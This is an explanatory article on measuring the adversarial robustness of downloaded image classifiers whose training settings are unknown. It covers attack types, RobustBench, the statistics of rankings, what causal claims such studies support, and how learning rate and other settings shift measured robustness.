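# Testing adversarial robustness on pretrained models whose training settings are unknown

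## What a downloaded model contains and what it leaves out

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to cause errors. Researchers measure it by attacking a model and counting how often the attack works. In many studies, they attack a model that somebody else trained. They download a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights, or numbers, that the network learned, and they often lack a full account of the training. The missing details matter because training settings affect robustness. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) varied only the learning rate of an image classifier, and its accuracy under one type of attack ranged from 0% to 49%.

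Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, appear repeatedly. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. ImageNet has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes.

### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. Let x be the image, y its correct label, f the classifier and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that solves

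$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f(x+\delta),\, y)$$

Here ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The ℓ∞ norm, written ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single pixel value. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255, the usual one for CIFAR-10, lets the attacker raise or lower every value by up to 8. Some studies instead use the ℓ2 norm, which limits the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that such limits match real threats poorly, but defend them because a precise budget makes a robustness claim testable, and because a model that fails within the budget will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks.

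Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Suppose the model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, a clean accuracy of 90%, and an attack then finds perturbations that make the model misclassify 400 of those 900. The model still gets 500 images right, so its robust accuracy is 50%. The attack success rate depends on which images are counted. It is 44% over the 900 images that the model first classified correctly. It is 50% if defined as the complement of robust accuracy, because the 100 images that the model got wrong without any attack also count as successes. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on this point. Zimmer and Karame use the complement, and their formula for robust accuracy is unusual because it compares the prediction under attack with the prediction before it, not with the correct label.

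The 50% in this example is an upper bound, because a better attack might lower it by finding perturbations for some of the 500 surviving images. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that computing the exact value is intractable in general, and that for the usual budgets it is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Nearly every published robust accuracy is therefore measured against a particular attack.

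Attacks differ in what the attacker can see. A white-box attack uses the target's weights and its gradients, which show how changing each pixel would affect the loss. A query attack uses only the target's outputs and a limited number of queries. Zimmer and Karame allow 500, and their attack tries random changes to square patches of the image. Some query attacks need the model's score for every class, while others need only the top label. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate, a different model that they have full access to, and then tries it on the target. Its success depends on how similar the two models are; Zimmer and Karame use ten surrogates together. Anyone who has downloaded a checkpoint can run all three kinds of attack on it, but if a company offers a model only through an online interface, attackers can use only query and transfer attacks.

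Ordinary training gives almost no protection. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard of RobustBench, a public collection of robust classifiers, a conventionally trained network has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%. The standard remedy is adversarial training. For each batch of images, the training program first attacks the network as it currently stands and then updates the weights θ on the attacked images, so that training as a whole aims at

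$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\Big]$$

The inner attack is usually projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step that raises the loss and then pulls any pixel value outside the budget back to its limit. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compares human observers with four ImageNet classifiers trained using three such steps at a budget of 4/255. With three attack steps, each weight update takes roughly four times the computation of an ordinary one. The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench reaches a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports an average drop of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset and budget, compared with ordinary networks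 of the same or a similar architecture.

### What a training run fixes

Zimmer and Karame describe their default training run in enough detail to follow. Before training, the trainer chooses an architecture and a dataset. They used ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, and CIFAR-10, with a fifth of the images held back for validation (checking progress on images outside the training set). A dataset's name can be an incomplete description of the training data. For example, the CIFAR-10 model at the top of RobustBench also used 300 million synthetic images. The trainer then chooses the augmentation, random changes such as shifts and mirroring that vary the images from one pass to the next. A seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, determines the initial weights and the order of the images.

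The optimizer is the rule that turns errors into changes of the weights. Zimmer and Karame use stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which at each step t draws a batch of B images and computes

$$g_t = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \nabla_\theta L_i + \lambda\theta_t, \qquad v_t = \mu v_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta v_t$$

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Weight decay λ pulls the weights towards zero, and momentum μ carries over part of the previous step. The defaults are η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005, μ = 0.9 and a batch size of B = 128, with a schedule that lowers the learning rate along a cosine curve. An epoch is one full pass over the training data. With 40,000 images it takes 313 updates, so the maximum of 200 epochs is about 62,600 updates. Zimmer and Karame use early stopping, which ends training once results on the validation images no longer improve, and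 at the default settings their runs lasted 186 epochs on average. Adversarial training also has settings for the budget, the number of attack steps and their size.

After training, somebody also chooses which run to publish, and papers describe this choice less often. Zimmer and Karame average their measurements over three independent runs, but a released file holds the weights from only one. The person who uploaded it may have trained once, or tried twenty seeds and several learning rates and kept the best result.

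### What the weights file holds

A weights file is essentially a list of named arrays of numbers. The names and shapes of the arrays show how many layers the network has, how wide they are and how many classes it distinguishes. Counting the entries gives the number of parameters, which ranges from 44.5 million to 197.8 million for the four classifiers of Reznik and colleagues.

The file does not fully specify the architecture either. Most activation functions, the non-linear operations between layers, have no weights, so the file contains no arrays for them. The code that prepares the input is often separate too. For example, the RobustBench package documentation by Croce and colleagues includes a network that subtracts a fixed mean from each of the three colour channels and divides by a fixed standard deviation before the first layer. Anyone who loads the weights without those six constants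 is testing a different classifier.

The rest of the training history is missing from the file. This includes the data, augmentation, optimizer, learning rate and schedule, weight decay, batch size, number of epochs, stopping rule, seed and number of discarded runs, all of which helped determine the final weights. An evaluator has to look for these details in whatever came with the file, such as a paper, code repository or model page, and sometimes finds enough for a fair outline. For example, Reznik and colleagues could report that one of their four classifiers was trained on a shorter schedule with stochastic gradient descent, while the other three were trained for 300 epochs with the AdamW optimizer and stronger augmentation.

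Standard catalogue entries give less detail. The example record in the documentation by Croce and colleagues has twelve fields: the paper's title, authors, link and venue, the dataset, the architecture, the perturbation budget, the number of forward passes, whether the model used additional training data, and three accuracies. It has no field for the learning rate, the number of epochs or the seed.

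### Why researchers use downloaded models

The most obvious reason to download a model is the compute needed to train one. Zimmer and Karame estimate that adversarial training can take up to 40 GPU hours for a single CIFAR-10 model. At that rate, comparing ten training methods with three runs each could take 1,200 GPU hours before anyone runs an attack. ImageNet has 24 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, at a higher resolution.

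Downloaded models also make studies comparable, because every group can test its attacks on the same files. If each group trained its own targets, nobody could tell whether a new attack was stronger or its targets weaker. Before shared collections existed, researchers commonly tried new attacks on the same two published defences. Croce and colleagues thought two models were too few, and warned that some attacks might already be overfitting to them.

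The last reason is that organisations without the means to train a network use a published one, and an attacker can download the same file. These organisations need to know how robust that file is, whatever its history. Published checkpoints also become parts of other models. Reznik and colleagues had to exclude three models from a follow-up test because each built on a checkpoint they had already used.

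RobustBench is the main public collection of robust image classifiers. It has a leaderboard and a library, the Model Zoo, which loads most of the listed models with two lines of code. The maintainers test each model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. They accept only classifiers that have usable gradients, give the same output for the same input and run no optimization while classifying, because defences that break these rules often hinder the standard attacks without making the model much more robust. Submitters must also supply a public paper and the checkpoint, though they can ask the maintainers to keep the checkpoint private. Croce and colleagues' entry rules do not require training code.

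Bunzel counted 186 robust models on the leaderboards in July 2026, and 162 of them are in the package tables of Croce and colleagues, which also give the accuracies below. CIFAR-100 is a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

| Dataset and budget | Robust models listed | Robust models to download | Highest robust accuracy among downloads | Clean accuracy of that model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
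| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 75 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 84.97% | 95.54% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 38 | 42.66% | 75.22% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 29 | 59.68% | 78.62% |

The CIFAR-10 entries date from 2018 to 2024, so the collection no longer represents the newest work, but researchers still rely on it. *Auto-ART* (2026) tried an automated testing tool on ten of the collection's CIFAR-10 models, whose robust accuracies range from 43.21% to 70.69%. Reznik and colleagues took two of their four main classifiers from the collection, then checked their findings on 17 more.

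### Re-measurement and retraining

Re-measurement means repeating an evaluation on the same checkpoint. The RobustBench maintainers do this independently for each submitted checkpoint, and their results can differ from the original claims. In the example record above, the paper reported a robust accuracy of 58%, but the maintainers measured 53.42%. Reznik and colleagues did the same on a small scale when they confirmed the published accuracies of their four classifiers on the same 1,000 images.

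A re-measured robustness score still depends on the attack and the test images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a lighter version of AutoAttack, with three of the four attacks and 40 steps instead of 100, and obtained scores about 0.5% above those on the leaderboard. At the same budget, the ImageNet classifier Swin-L has a robust accuracy of 62.3% on the sample that Reznik and colleagues used and 59.56% on RobustBench. A change of attack can also reverse a ranking. One CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench adds an operation to the model that leads the table. Its score under AutoAttack was 75.28%, which would have put it first, but an attack suited to the added operation lowered the score to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the model without the addition. Anyone who has the model files can investigate such discrepancies, because the weights stay the same.

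Retraining means training a new model from the reported recipe and evaluating it. This tests whether the training method would produce a similar model again. A new seed leads to different weights, so the result can shift even when the recipe is complete. If settings are missing, whoever retrains the model has to guess them, and those guesses may cause any gap between the old and new results.

A released checkpoint lets researchers re-measure a model's robustness, but it is not enough to test the method that trained it. Anyone can check the leading CIFAR-10 model's 73.71% robust accuracy by downloading its weights, the test images and an attack for free. Testing whether its training method reliably produces models that good requires the 300 million synthetic images or a way to generate them, every setting from the augmentation to the stopping rule, and enough computing time for several runs.

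## Deciding what a study of downloaded models can claim

A study can report a robustness score for one downloaded model without knowing its training settings, but it needs those settings to explain why the score is high. An evaluator should therefore decide what the study will claim before choosing an attack.

Take an invented example. A study downloads six robust ImageNet classifiers, three with architecture P and three with architecture Q, and its researchers know little about how anyone trained them. They run AutoAttack on all six with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and the same 5,000 validation images. The P models reach robust accuracies of 58%, 55% and 52%, and the Q models reach 53%, 50% and 47%. On average, the P group leads by five points. The researchers might want to make any of four claims:

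- a measurement: model P1 has a robust accuracy of 58% under this attack
- a ranking: model P1 is more robust than model Q1
- a cause: architecture P makes classifiers more robust than architecture Q does
- a method: the way P1's developers trained it yields robust classifiers

### Measurements and rankings

Two models with identical weights would get the same robust accuracy under the same input code, attack and test images, even if they were trained with different settings, such as the learning rate. The study can therefore report P1's 58% robust accuracy without knowing how P1 was trained, provided that the attack is sound.

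Carlini and colleagues list several checks on an attack, all of which need only the checkpoint. An attack with many steps should beat an attack with one step. A larger perturbation budget should raise the success rate, and at a very large budget accuracy should fall to the level of random guessing. Attacks that ignore gradients should rarely succeed where gradient-based attacks fail. If they often do, the gradients are probably a poor guide and the measured robustness is too high.

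The training history can still make a robustness estimate too high. Carlini and colleagues warn that testing a model with the same attack its developers used in training is likely to overestimate its robustness, so an evaluator who does not know the training attack should try several different ones. If the training data included some of the test images, the 58% is correct for the 5,000 images tested but probably too high for new ones.

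The choice of test images adds sampling error. For a robust accuracy p on n images, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n), or 0.7 points for P1. This gives a 95% interval of about 1.4 points either side of 58%. A ranking can be more precise than that, because both models face the same images and only the images on which they differ count. Suppose P1 survives the attack on 500 images where Q1 fails, and Q1 survives on 250 where P1 fails. With b = 500 and c = 250, the difference is (b − c)/n, or 5 points, and its standard error is

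$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = 0.54 \text{ points}$$

The 95% interval runs from 3.9 to 6.1 points, so P1 is more robust than Q1 under this attack. P3 and Q1 are only one point apart. If they also differ on 750 images, the interval includes zero and we cannot tell which is more robust.

A ranking also requires one team to test both models in the same way, because scores copied from different papers can disagree. In *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) audited 152 papers on models for satellite images. They found 252 cases in which at least two papers reported a result for the same model, benchmark, metric and type of evaluation. The median disagreement was 0.1 points, but 47 cases differed by five points or more. One model scored 30.1 in one paper and 62.2 in another. The papers gave too little detail to establish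 whether their procedures matched. A disagreement of that size could create or erase the whole gap in the six-model study.

Even with identical tests, a ranking compares upper bounds on the models' robust accuracy. If AutoAttack suits the Q models better than the P models, P1 may lead only because its weaknesses are harder to find. A better attack has already reversed one ranking on RobustBench. This is a reason to strengthen the attack even when the learning rate is known.

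### Causes

A claim about a cause compares a model with one that usually does not exist, namely the same model trained in the same way with one thing changed. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, express this as a formula. For a recipe ψ, a change a and an outcome y, the effect of the change is

$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = \mathbb{E}[y(a) \mid \psi] - \mathbb{E}[y(\varnothing) \mid \psi]$$

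The first term is the average outcome with the change and the second is the average without it. Both averages are over the random variation between runs, and both use the same ψ. In the six-model study, the two groups may have had quite different training. Write R(P, ψ_P) for the average robust accuracy of architecture P under the training that the P models received, including their data, and R(Q, ψ_Q) for the Q models. The gap then splits into two parts:

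$$R(P,\psi_P)-R(Q,\psi_Q) = \underbrace{R(P,\psi_P)-R(Q,\psi_P)}_{\text{architecture}} + \underbrace{R(Q,\psi_P)-R(Q,\psi_Q)}_{\text{training}}$$

Nobody has trained architecture Q the way the P models were trained, so R(Q, ψ_P) is unknown, and the five-point difference could come from architecture and training in any proportion. If the P group's training would have raised the Q models by seven points, then architecture P scores two points lower than Q under the same training.

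Training is a confounder if it affects robustness and differs along with the factor under study. Accounting for a confounder can reverse a result. *Battle of the Backbones* (Goldblum, Souri and colleagues, 2023) compared publicly available backbones, the pretrained networks that others build on by fine-tuning. Backbones trained on labelled images did better than those trained without labels, but they had often learned from larger datasets. At equal dataset size, the models trained without labels did better. The comparison measured accuracy on ordinary tasks, not adversarial robustness, but the same problem arises whenever data and method vary together.

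Release date can also be a confounder. König and colleagues point out that newer language models need much less compute to reach a given benchmark score. This could be because architectures have improved, or because developers increasingly choose training data that resembles the benchmarks. Telling these explanations apart requires a record of the training data, but developers often release the weights without disclosing the data mix.

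For the six classifiers, at least ten explanations remain:

| Possible explanation of the five-point gap | What would test it |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack is less effective against the P models | Stronger and more varied attacks on the same files |
| The 5,000 images happen to favour the P models | More test images |
| The P models had more or better training data | Training both architectures on the same data |
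| The P models had longer training, stronger augmentation or more attack steps | Training both architectures with the same recipe |
| The P models have more parameters | Comparing models of equal size |
| The P models are newer and benefited from several improvements at once | Adding the improvements to Q one at a time |
| The P models' developers tried more settings and published the best result | Equal tuning for both architectures |
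| The three P models build on one unusually good backbone | Models with independent origins |
| The P models had lucky seeds | Several runs of each recipe |
| Architecture P is more robust | A gap that persists when everything above is equal |

The six files are enough to check the attack and the sample of images. Most of the other tests need training records or new training runs. Statistical adjustment across a large collection of models can sometimes help, but only with recorded confounders.

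Six models is also a very small sample. There are 20 ways to divide them into two labelled groups of three, and four of those give a gap of at least five points in either direction, so random labels would produce a gap this large a fifth of the time. Even if all three P models had beaten all three Q models, random labels would produce a gap as large as the observed one a tenth of the time.

A study can claim that architecture causes a difference in robustness when the training recipes are known, the models differ only in architecture, and there are enough runs to distinguish the effect from chance. Some developers release sets of models matched this way. In the long dispute over whether transformers are more robust than convolutional networks, the results depend heavily on which training settings each study matched.

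### Training methods

Suppose P1 came with a paper that proposes a new form of adversarial training. To credit the method with the 58%, a study needs the same controls as for any other causal claim, because the developers may also have used extra data or a larger network. It also needs several training runs, because the claim is about what the method usually produces and P1 came from one run.

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish the artifact that an experiment tests from the procedure that created it. If L(s) is the performance of a model trained from seed s, the procedure's performance is the average over all seeds, and n runs give the estimate

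$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \hat{L}(s_j)$$

A single checkpoint gives one result and doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. To measure this variation, Sellam and colleagues trained the language model BERT 25 times from different seeds, using a newer data collection because they could not obtain the exact original. The original BERT scored within the range of the 25 new models on most tasks, but it beat all of them on one task and lost to all of them on another. Either chance or differences in the training setup could explain these exceptions, so even 25 runs did not fully make up for incomplete information about the original training.

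The variation between runs can be nearly as large as the differences researchers want to study. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measures how often prompts get past a model's safety training. It found a standard deviation of 3.5 points between data recipes and 2.7 points between base models trained on the same recipe.

If the paper describes the training accurately, P1 shows that its method can produce a classifier that reaches 58% under this attack, but not how often it does so.

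The strongest sentences that the six-model study could print are these:

| Claim | Strongest sentence |
|---|---|
| Measurement | "Under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, checkpoint P1 classified 58.0% of 5,000 ImageNet validation images correctly (95% interval 56.6% to 59.4%); a stronger attack could lower this figure." |
| Ranking | "On the same images and under the same attack, checkpoint P1 scored 5.0 points higher than Q1 (95% interval 3.9 to 6.1)." |
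| Cause | "The three P checkpoints averaged five points more than the three Q checkpoints, but their training also differed in ways we could not determine, so we do not know whether the architecture contributed to the gap." |
| Method | "One released checkpoint, which its developers report training with this method, reached 58.0%; we do not know how often the method produces such a model." |

### A study that states its limits

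Reznik and colleagues faced much the same situation with real models when they studied whether robust classifiers sort images into categories as people do. For each pair of their four classifiers, they used an image generator to search for pictures that the two classifiers confidently put in different classes. They then showed 1,008 such pictures to 60 people, who chose between the two classes. Ten people judged each picture.

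Each classifier agreed with the human choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures designed to make it disagree with another model, where guessing would give 50%. The majority vote of the other viewers predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The 17 additional RobustBench models, which were not used to make the pictures, agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% agreement between people.

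The paper's main conclusion, stated in its title, is that robustness does not entail human-like categorization. This conclusion does not depend on knowing how the models were trained, because a few robust models that categorize differently from people are enough to refute the entailment.

Explaining the differences between models would be harder. On images designed to make other models disagree, the two convolutional networks matched people better than the two transformers did, on a score that takes confidence into account. Reznik and colleagues do not attribute this difference to architecture, writing that they "do not make causal claims about differences in human alignment between models". The 17 additional models differed in adversarial training method, pretraining, data filtering and augmentation. They also note that with only one checkpoint per model, they cannot tell whether a result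 reflects the model family or something specific to one trained instance, such as its initial weights.

One of their inferences goes beyond the 17 models they tested. They found no significant correlation between robust accuracy and agreement with people across those models, and they conclude that further gains in robustness should not be expected, by themselves, to improve that agreement. The finding is sound as a description of the 17 models but weaker as a forecast, because differences in training could hide a real effect as easily as they could create a false one.

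### Whether a disclaimer is enough

Goldblum and colleagues concede that the available checkpoints differed in amount of tuning, data and architecture, which makes an exact like-for-like comparison infeasible. They argue that the comparison of existing checkpoints is still "the relevant one for practitioners". Someone who chooses one of the six classifiers gets its training along with its architecture. If P1 is the most robust, it is the best choice on that criterion, even if all of its advantage comes from extra data. A controlled experiment on small models trained from scratch might answer the scientific question but still lead that person to choose the wrong model.

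One objection is that readers will treat a ranking as an explanation whatever the limitations section contains. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) warn that readers remember one headline number and take it as a property of the model. They compared eight pretrained architectures on chest X-rays of children, first training only the last layer of each and then the whole network. The architectures ranked differently under the two kinds of training, so a reader who saw only one ranking could mistake an effect of training for an effect of architecture. Their claim that training mattered more than architecture is less well supported. They report a spread of 0.026 between architectures and an average effect of 0.044 from the training choice, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the scores in their results table range from 0.893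 to 0.974, a spread of 0.081.

In *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, Gershman and Ullman (2023) tested how people read such statements by giving participants sentences about invented terms, such as "Themaglin is associated with Pneuben". Even when participants had the option of answering that a third factor explained the association, 47% chose a causal reading. When the sentence mentioned an increased risk or probability, most participants inferred that the first thing caused the second. Replacing "improves robustness" with "is associated with higher robustness" may therefore do more to protect the author from criticism than to keep readers from inferring a cause.

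Chatbots can also drop a paper's qualifications when they summarize it. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 chatbot summaries with the original texts. Three of the ten models tested broadened the conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, for example by omitting a number or by turning a past-tense result into a general statement in the present tense. Claude models did this least. All ten models date from March 2025 or earlier and have since been superseded, so the rates may not hold for current systems.

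Both experiments give good reason to put the limit next to the result, though neither shows that disclaimers are useless. Gershman and Ullman tested members of the public on isolated sentences, not machine learning researchers on papers with a limitations section, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not study causal claims in particular. Reznik and colleagues state their limit clearly near the end of the paper, but their abstract reports a weak match with people "for the two convolutional models", which a reader who stops there could easily take as a finding about convolutional networks in general. In the six-model study, "three P checkpoints averaged 55%" is safer than "P models are more robust", because it keeps the number of models and the past tense. The sentence about unknown training belongs in the abstract and the table caption as well as in the limitations section.

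### What conferences ask authors to disclose

Publication rules do not settle what a study of downloaded models can claim. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine learning conferences, rejects papers that omit its checklist. Under the checklist, authors who use somebody else's model must credit its creators, state the version and licence, and give a web address if possible. The request to document training is in a separate item, for authors who release a new model. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for conferences on language processing, similarly asks users of existing models to cite the creators and state the version. A study of six downloaded classifiers could meet both sets of requirements without reporting the classifiers' learning rates or training data.

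On the NeurIPS checklist, authors must also say whether they specify all training and test details "necessary to understand the results". The training details of a downloaded model are essential for a causal claim but arguably unnecessary for a measurement. Authors may answer "N/A" when the information is not available, or "No" with a justification. NeurIPS asks them to name strong assumptions, to consider whether they tested only a few runs, and to state which sources of variation their error bars cover. The intervals in the six-model study cover only the choice of test images. NeurIPS instructs reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations.

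Corley and colleagues ask researchers in their field to mark every baseline score as copied or rerun, report variation between seeds where feasible, and use controls to separate the effects of data, architecture and algorithm. They also ask for released weights, which 39% of the papers they audited did not provide. Carlini and colleagues add that the released model should be the one the paper evaluated, since a substitute makes later comparisons inexact.

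A study of downloaded models would benefit from a table with one row per checkpoint, listing its source, exact version, training data, augmentation, schedule, training attack and number of runs, with "unknown" for anything undocumented. Making the table takes a few hours and no computing time. If the table for the six classifiers showed that all three P models used synthetic images and no Q model did, readers would see why the five-point difference cannot be attributed to the architecture.

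## How far training settings move measured robustness

How much an unknown learning rate matters depends on the kind of model. Among classifiers with ordinary training, changing the learning rate alone can move robust accuracy under a transfer attack by almost 50 points. Among adversarially trained classifiers, most of the single changes to training settings that have been tested moved robust accuracy by less than eight points, although weakening the attack used in training can lower it by about 20 points.

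### Ordinary training, one setting at a time

Zimmer and Karame trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10, changing one setting at a time and keeping the others at their defaults. They varied the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.4, weight decay from 0.000001 to 0.01, momentum from 0.8 to 0.99 and batch size from 32 to 2,048. They ran their ten-surrogate transfer attack and their 500-query attack on every model, using 1,000 random test images and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The surrogates had different architectures but all used the default settings.

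Their robust accuracy does not depend on the correct label, so an image that the model misclassifies in the same way before and after the attack counts as a success. For a model with 83% clean accuracy, robust accuracy under the usual definition could be up to 17 percentage points lower than the reported figure.

These are the results for single models at some of the 15 learning rates:

| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under transfer | Robust accuracy under queries |
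|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.002 | 91% | 15% | 20% |
| 0.004 | 92% | 5% | 21% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.1 (default) | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 0% | 26% |

Suppose an evaluator downloads two of these models, one trained with a learning rate of 0.1 and the other with 0.0001. They have the same architecture and training data, and neither file records the learning rate. The low-rate model leads by 48 points under the transfer attack but trails by 13 under the query attack. An evaluator who ran only one of the attacks would see a clear winner and not know that the other attack reverses the ranking.

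The unusual definition of robust accuracy does not explain the reversal. Even if that definition counted every image the low-rate model misclassifies in the model's favour, its robust accuracy under the usual definition would still be about 31% under transfer attacks, compared with 0% for the default model. Under query attacks it would be at most 13%, compared with at least 21% for the default model.

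Most of the effect occurs at learning rates below 0.01. From 0.02 upwards, every model scores 0% under transfer attacks and between 22% and 29% under query attacks. So an evaluator who knows only that the developers used a conventional rate for this optimizer, near 0.1, has little uncertainty left about this one setting.

The other three settings have smaller effects on single models, though weight decay comes close. Each row gives the lowest and highest score across the values tested:

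| Setting varied | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under transfer | Robust accuracy under queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 83–95% | 0–49% | 13–29% |
| Weight decay | 79–95% | 0–41% | 16–34% |
| Batch size | 91–95% | 0–27% | 28–36% |
| Momentum | 84–95% | 0–4% | 17–29% |

Lower weight decay, larger batches and a lower learning rate all improve robustness to transfer attacks. Varying momentum between 0.8 and 0.95 makes almost no difference. At 0.99, clean accuracy drops to 84% and robust accuracy under query attacks drops to 17%, which looks more like training that went badly than a useful trade-off.

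Small differences in the query column are unreliable. The default settings appear in all four experiments and should score about the same each time, but their scores are 26%, 28%, 29% and 34%. With 1,000 images and a score near 30%, the standard error from the choice of images is about 1.4 points. That is too small to comfortably explain an eight-point spread, so the training runs probably differed as well. The drop from 26% to 13% is larger than this noise, but the full range of scores across batch sizes is not. The transfer results are noisy too. The 41% for weight decay comes from a single value, 0.000004, and the values on either side score 27% and 18%.

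Clean accuracy is only a partial sign of unusual training settings. A model trained with a batch size of 1,024 has 93% clean accuracy, two points below the default, and few evaluators would suspect unusual settings from that difference. Its robust accuracy under transfer attacks, however, is 12%, compared with 0% for the default.

Zimmer and Karame repeated the learning-rate experiment on ImageNet with 90 epochs of training. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised robust accuracy under transfer attacks from 11% to 20% and lowered it under query attacks from 34% to 12%, the same directions as on CIFAR-10. But clean accuracy fell from 69% to 47%. Because the models misclassified so many images before any attack, the choice of definition for robust accuracy could account for either change, so the ImageNet results are much weaker evidence than those on CIFAR-10.

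The largest effects in the paper's abstract, 64 points under transfer attacks and 28 under query attacks, come from ensembles whose members were each trained on a separate part of the data. An ensemble averages the outputs of several models, so these figures do not apply to a single downloaded model. For single models, the ranges are 49 points under transfer attacks and 16 under query attacks.

Changing the training settings can improve robustness to one attack without reducing robustness to the other. Zimmer and Karame also searched 100 combinations of all four settings. Their best single model reached 51% under transfer attacks and 30% under query attacks, with a clean accuracy of 87%. It had a learning rate of about 0.13, close to the default, but a much lower weight decay and a batch size of 1,024. They picked it because it did well on these attacks, so its scores are probably somewhat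 inflated. An adversarially trained model in the same comparison reached 69% under transfer attacks and 68% under query attacks, with almost the same clean accuracy.

### Why the two attacks disagree

Zimmer and Karame attribute the reversal to the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes. Some steps in their explanation have better support than others.

A high learning rate keeps the weights out of sharply curved minima of the loss, because the steps overshoot them. If a network has one weight θ and its loss near a minimum is aθ²/2, where a is the curvature, gradient descent with learning rate η replaces θ with (1 − ηa)θ at each step. The weight moves towards the minimum only if a is below 2/η. That limit is 20 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 20,000 at 0.0001. Real networks have millions of weights and train on random batches with momentum, so the rule holds only approximately.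 In earlier experiments cited by Zimmer and Karame, curvature also tended to fall as the ratio of learning rate to batch size rose, which would explain why a larger batch acts like a lower learning rate.

An attacker changes the image rather than the weights, so we also need to consider the curvature of the loss with respect to the pixels. For a given image, let σ be the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. A model is smooth if σ is small. Zimmer and Karame computed σ on 100 CIFAR-10 images and found that it tends to be larger in models trained at lower learning rates. They observed this correlation in their own models but did not prove that it must hold.

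For query attacks they rely on an inequality from earlier work. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, u the direction of greatest curvature, and c the increase in loss needed to make the model fail. The smallest perturbation δ that succeeds then satisfies

$$\frac{c}{\|g\|} - 2\sigma\frac{c^2}{\|g\|^3} \;\le\; \|\delta\| \;\le\; \frac{c}{g^{\top}u}$$

Suppose c = 1 and ‖g‖ = 2. If σ = 0.5, the attacker needs a perturbation of at least 0.375. This minimum falls to 0.25 if σ = 1 and to zero if σ = 2, so a smoother model, which has a smaller σ, has a stronger guarantee.

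However, a weaker guarantee does not in itself make a model easier to attack, because the smallest successful perturbation may lie well above the lower limit, and the upper limit does not contain σ. The inequality has no term for the number of queries, so it applies equally to an attacker who has the weights. It is consistent with the observation that smoother models better resist 500-query attacks, but it does not predict how much better.

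The theory for transfer attacks is less convincing. Zimmer and Karame adapt an upper bound on the probability that a perturbation fools both the surrogate and the target. The part of the bound that belongs to the target is

$$\frac{\xi}{\ell - \varepsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1+s}{2}}\right) - \sigma\varepsilon^2}$$

where ξ is the target's average loss on unmodified images, ℓ is the smallest loss it assigns to any wrong label, B limits the size of its gradient, and s is the greatest similarity between its gradients and the surrogate's. They conclude that this bound falls when the target becomes less smooth. But if σ rises and nothing else changes, the denominator shrinks and the bound goes up. The bound can fall only if another term, such as s, changes by enough to outweigh σ, and their proof does not establish that it does.

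Their measurements support the conclusion better than the bound does. They compared the gradients of targets trained at different learning rates with those of a surrogate trained at 0.1, using all 10,000 test images. The median cosine similarity was around 0.25 at high learning rates and approached zero at low ones, so at low rates the direction that increases the surrogate's loss fastest is nearly orthogonal to the one that increases the target's loss fastest.

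The low-rate model's 48% under transfer may be mainly due to its difference from the ten surrogates, which all had the default settings. An attacker with surrogates trained at 0.0001 might do much better. The experiment does not separate the target's own resistance from the effect of this mismatch.

### Adversarially trained models

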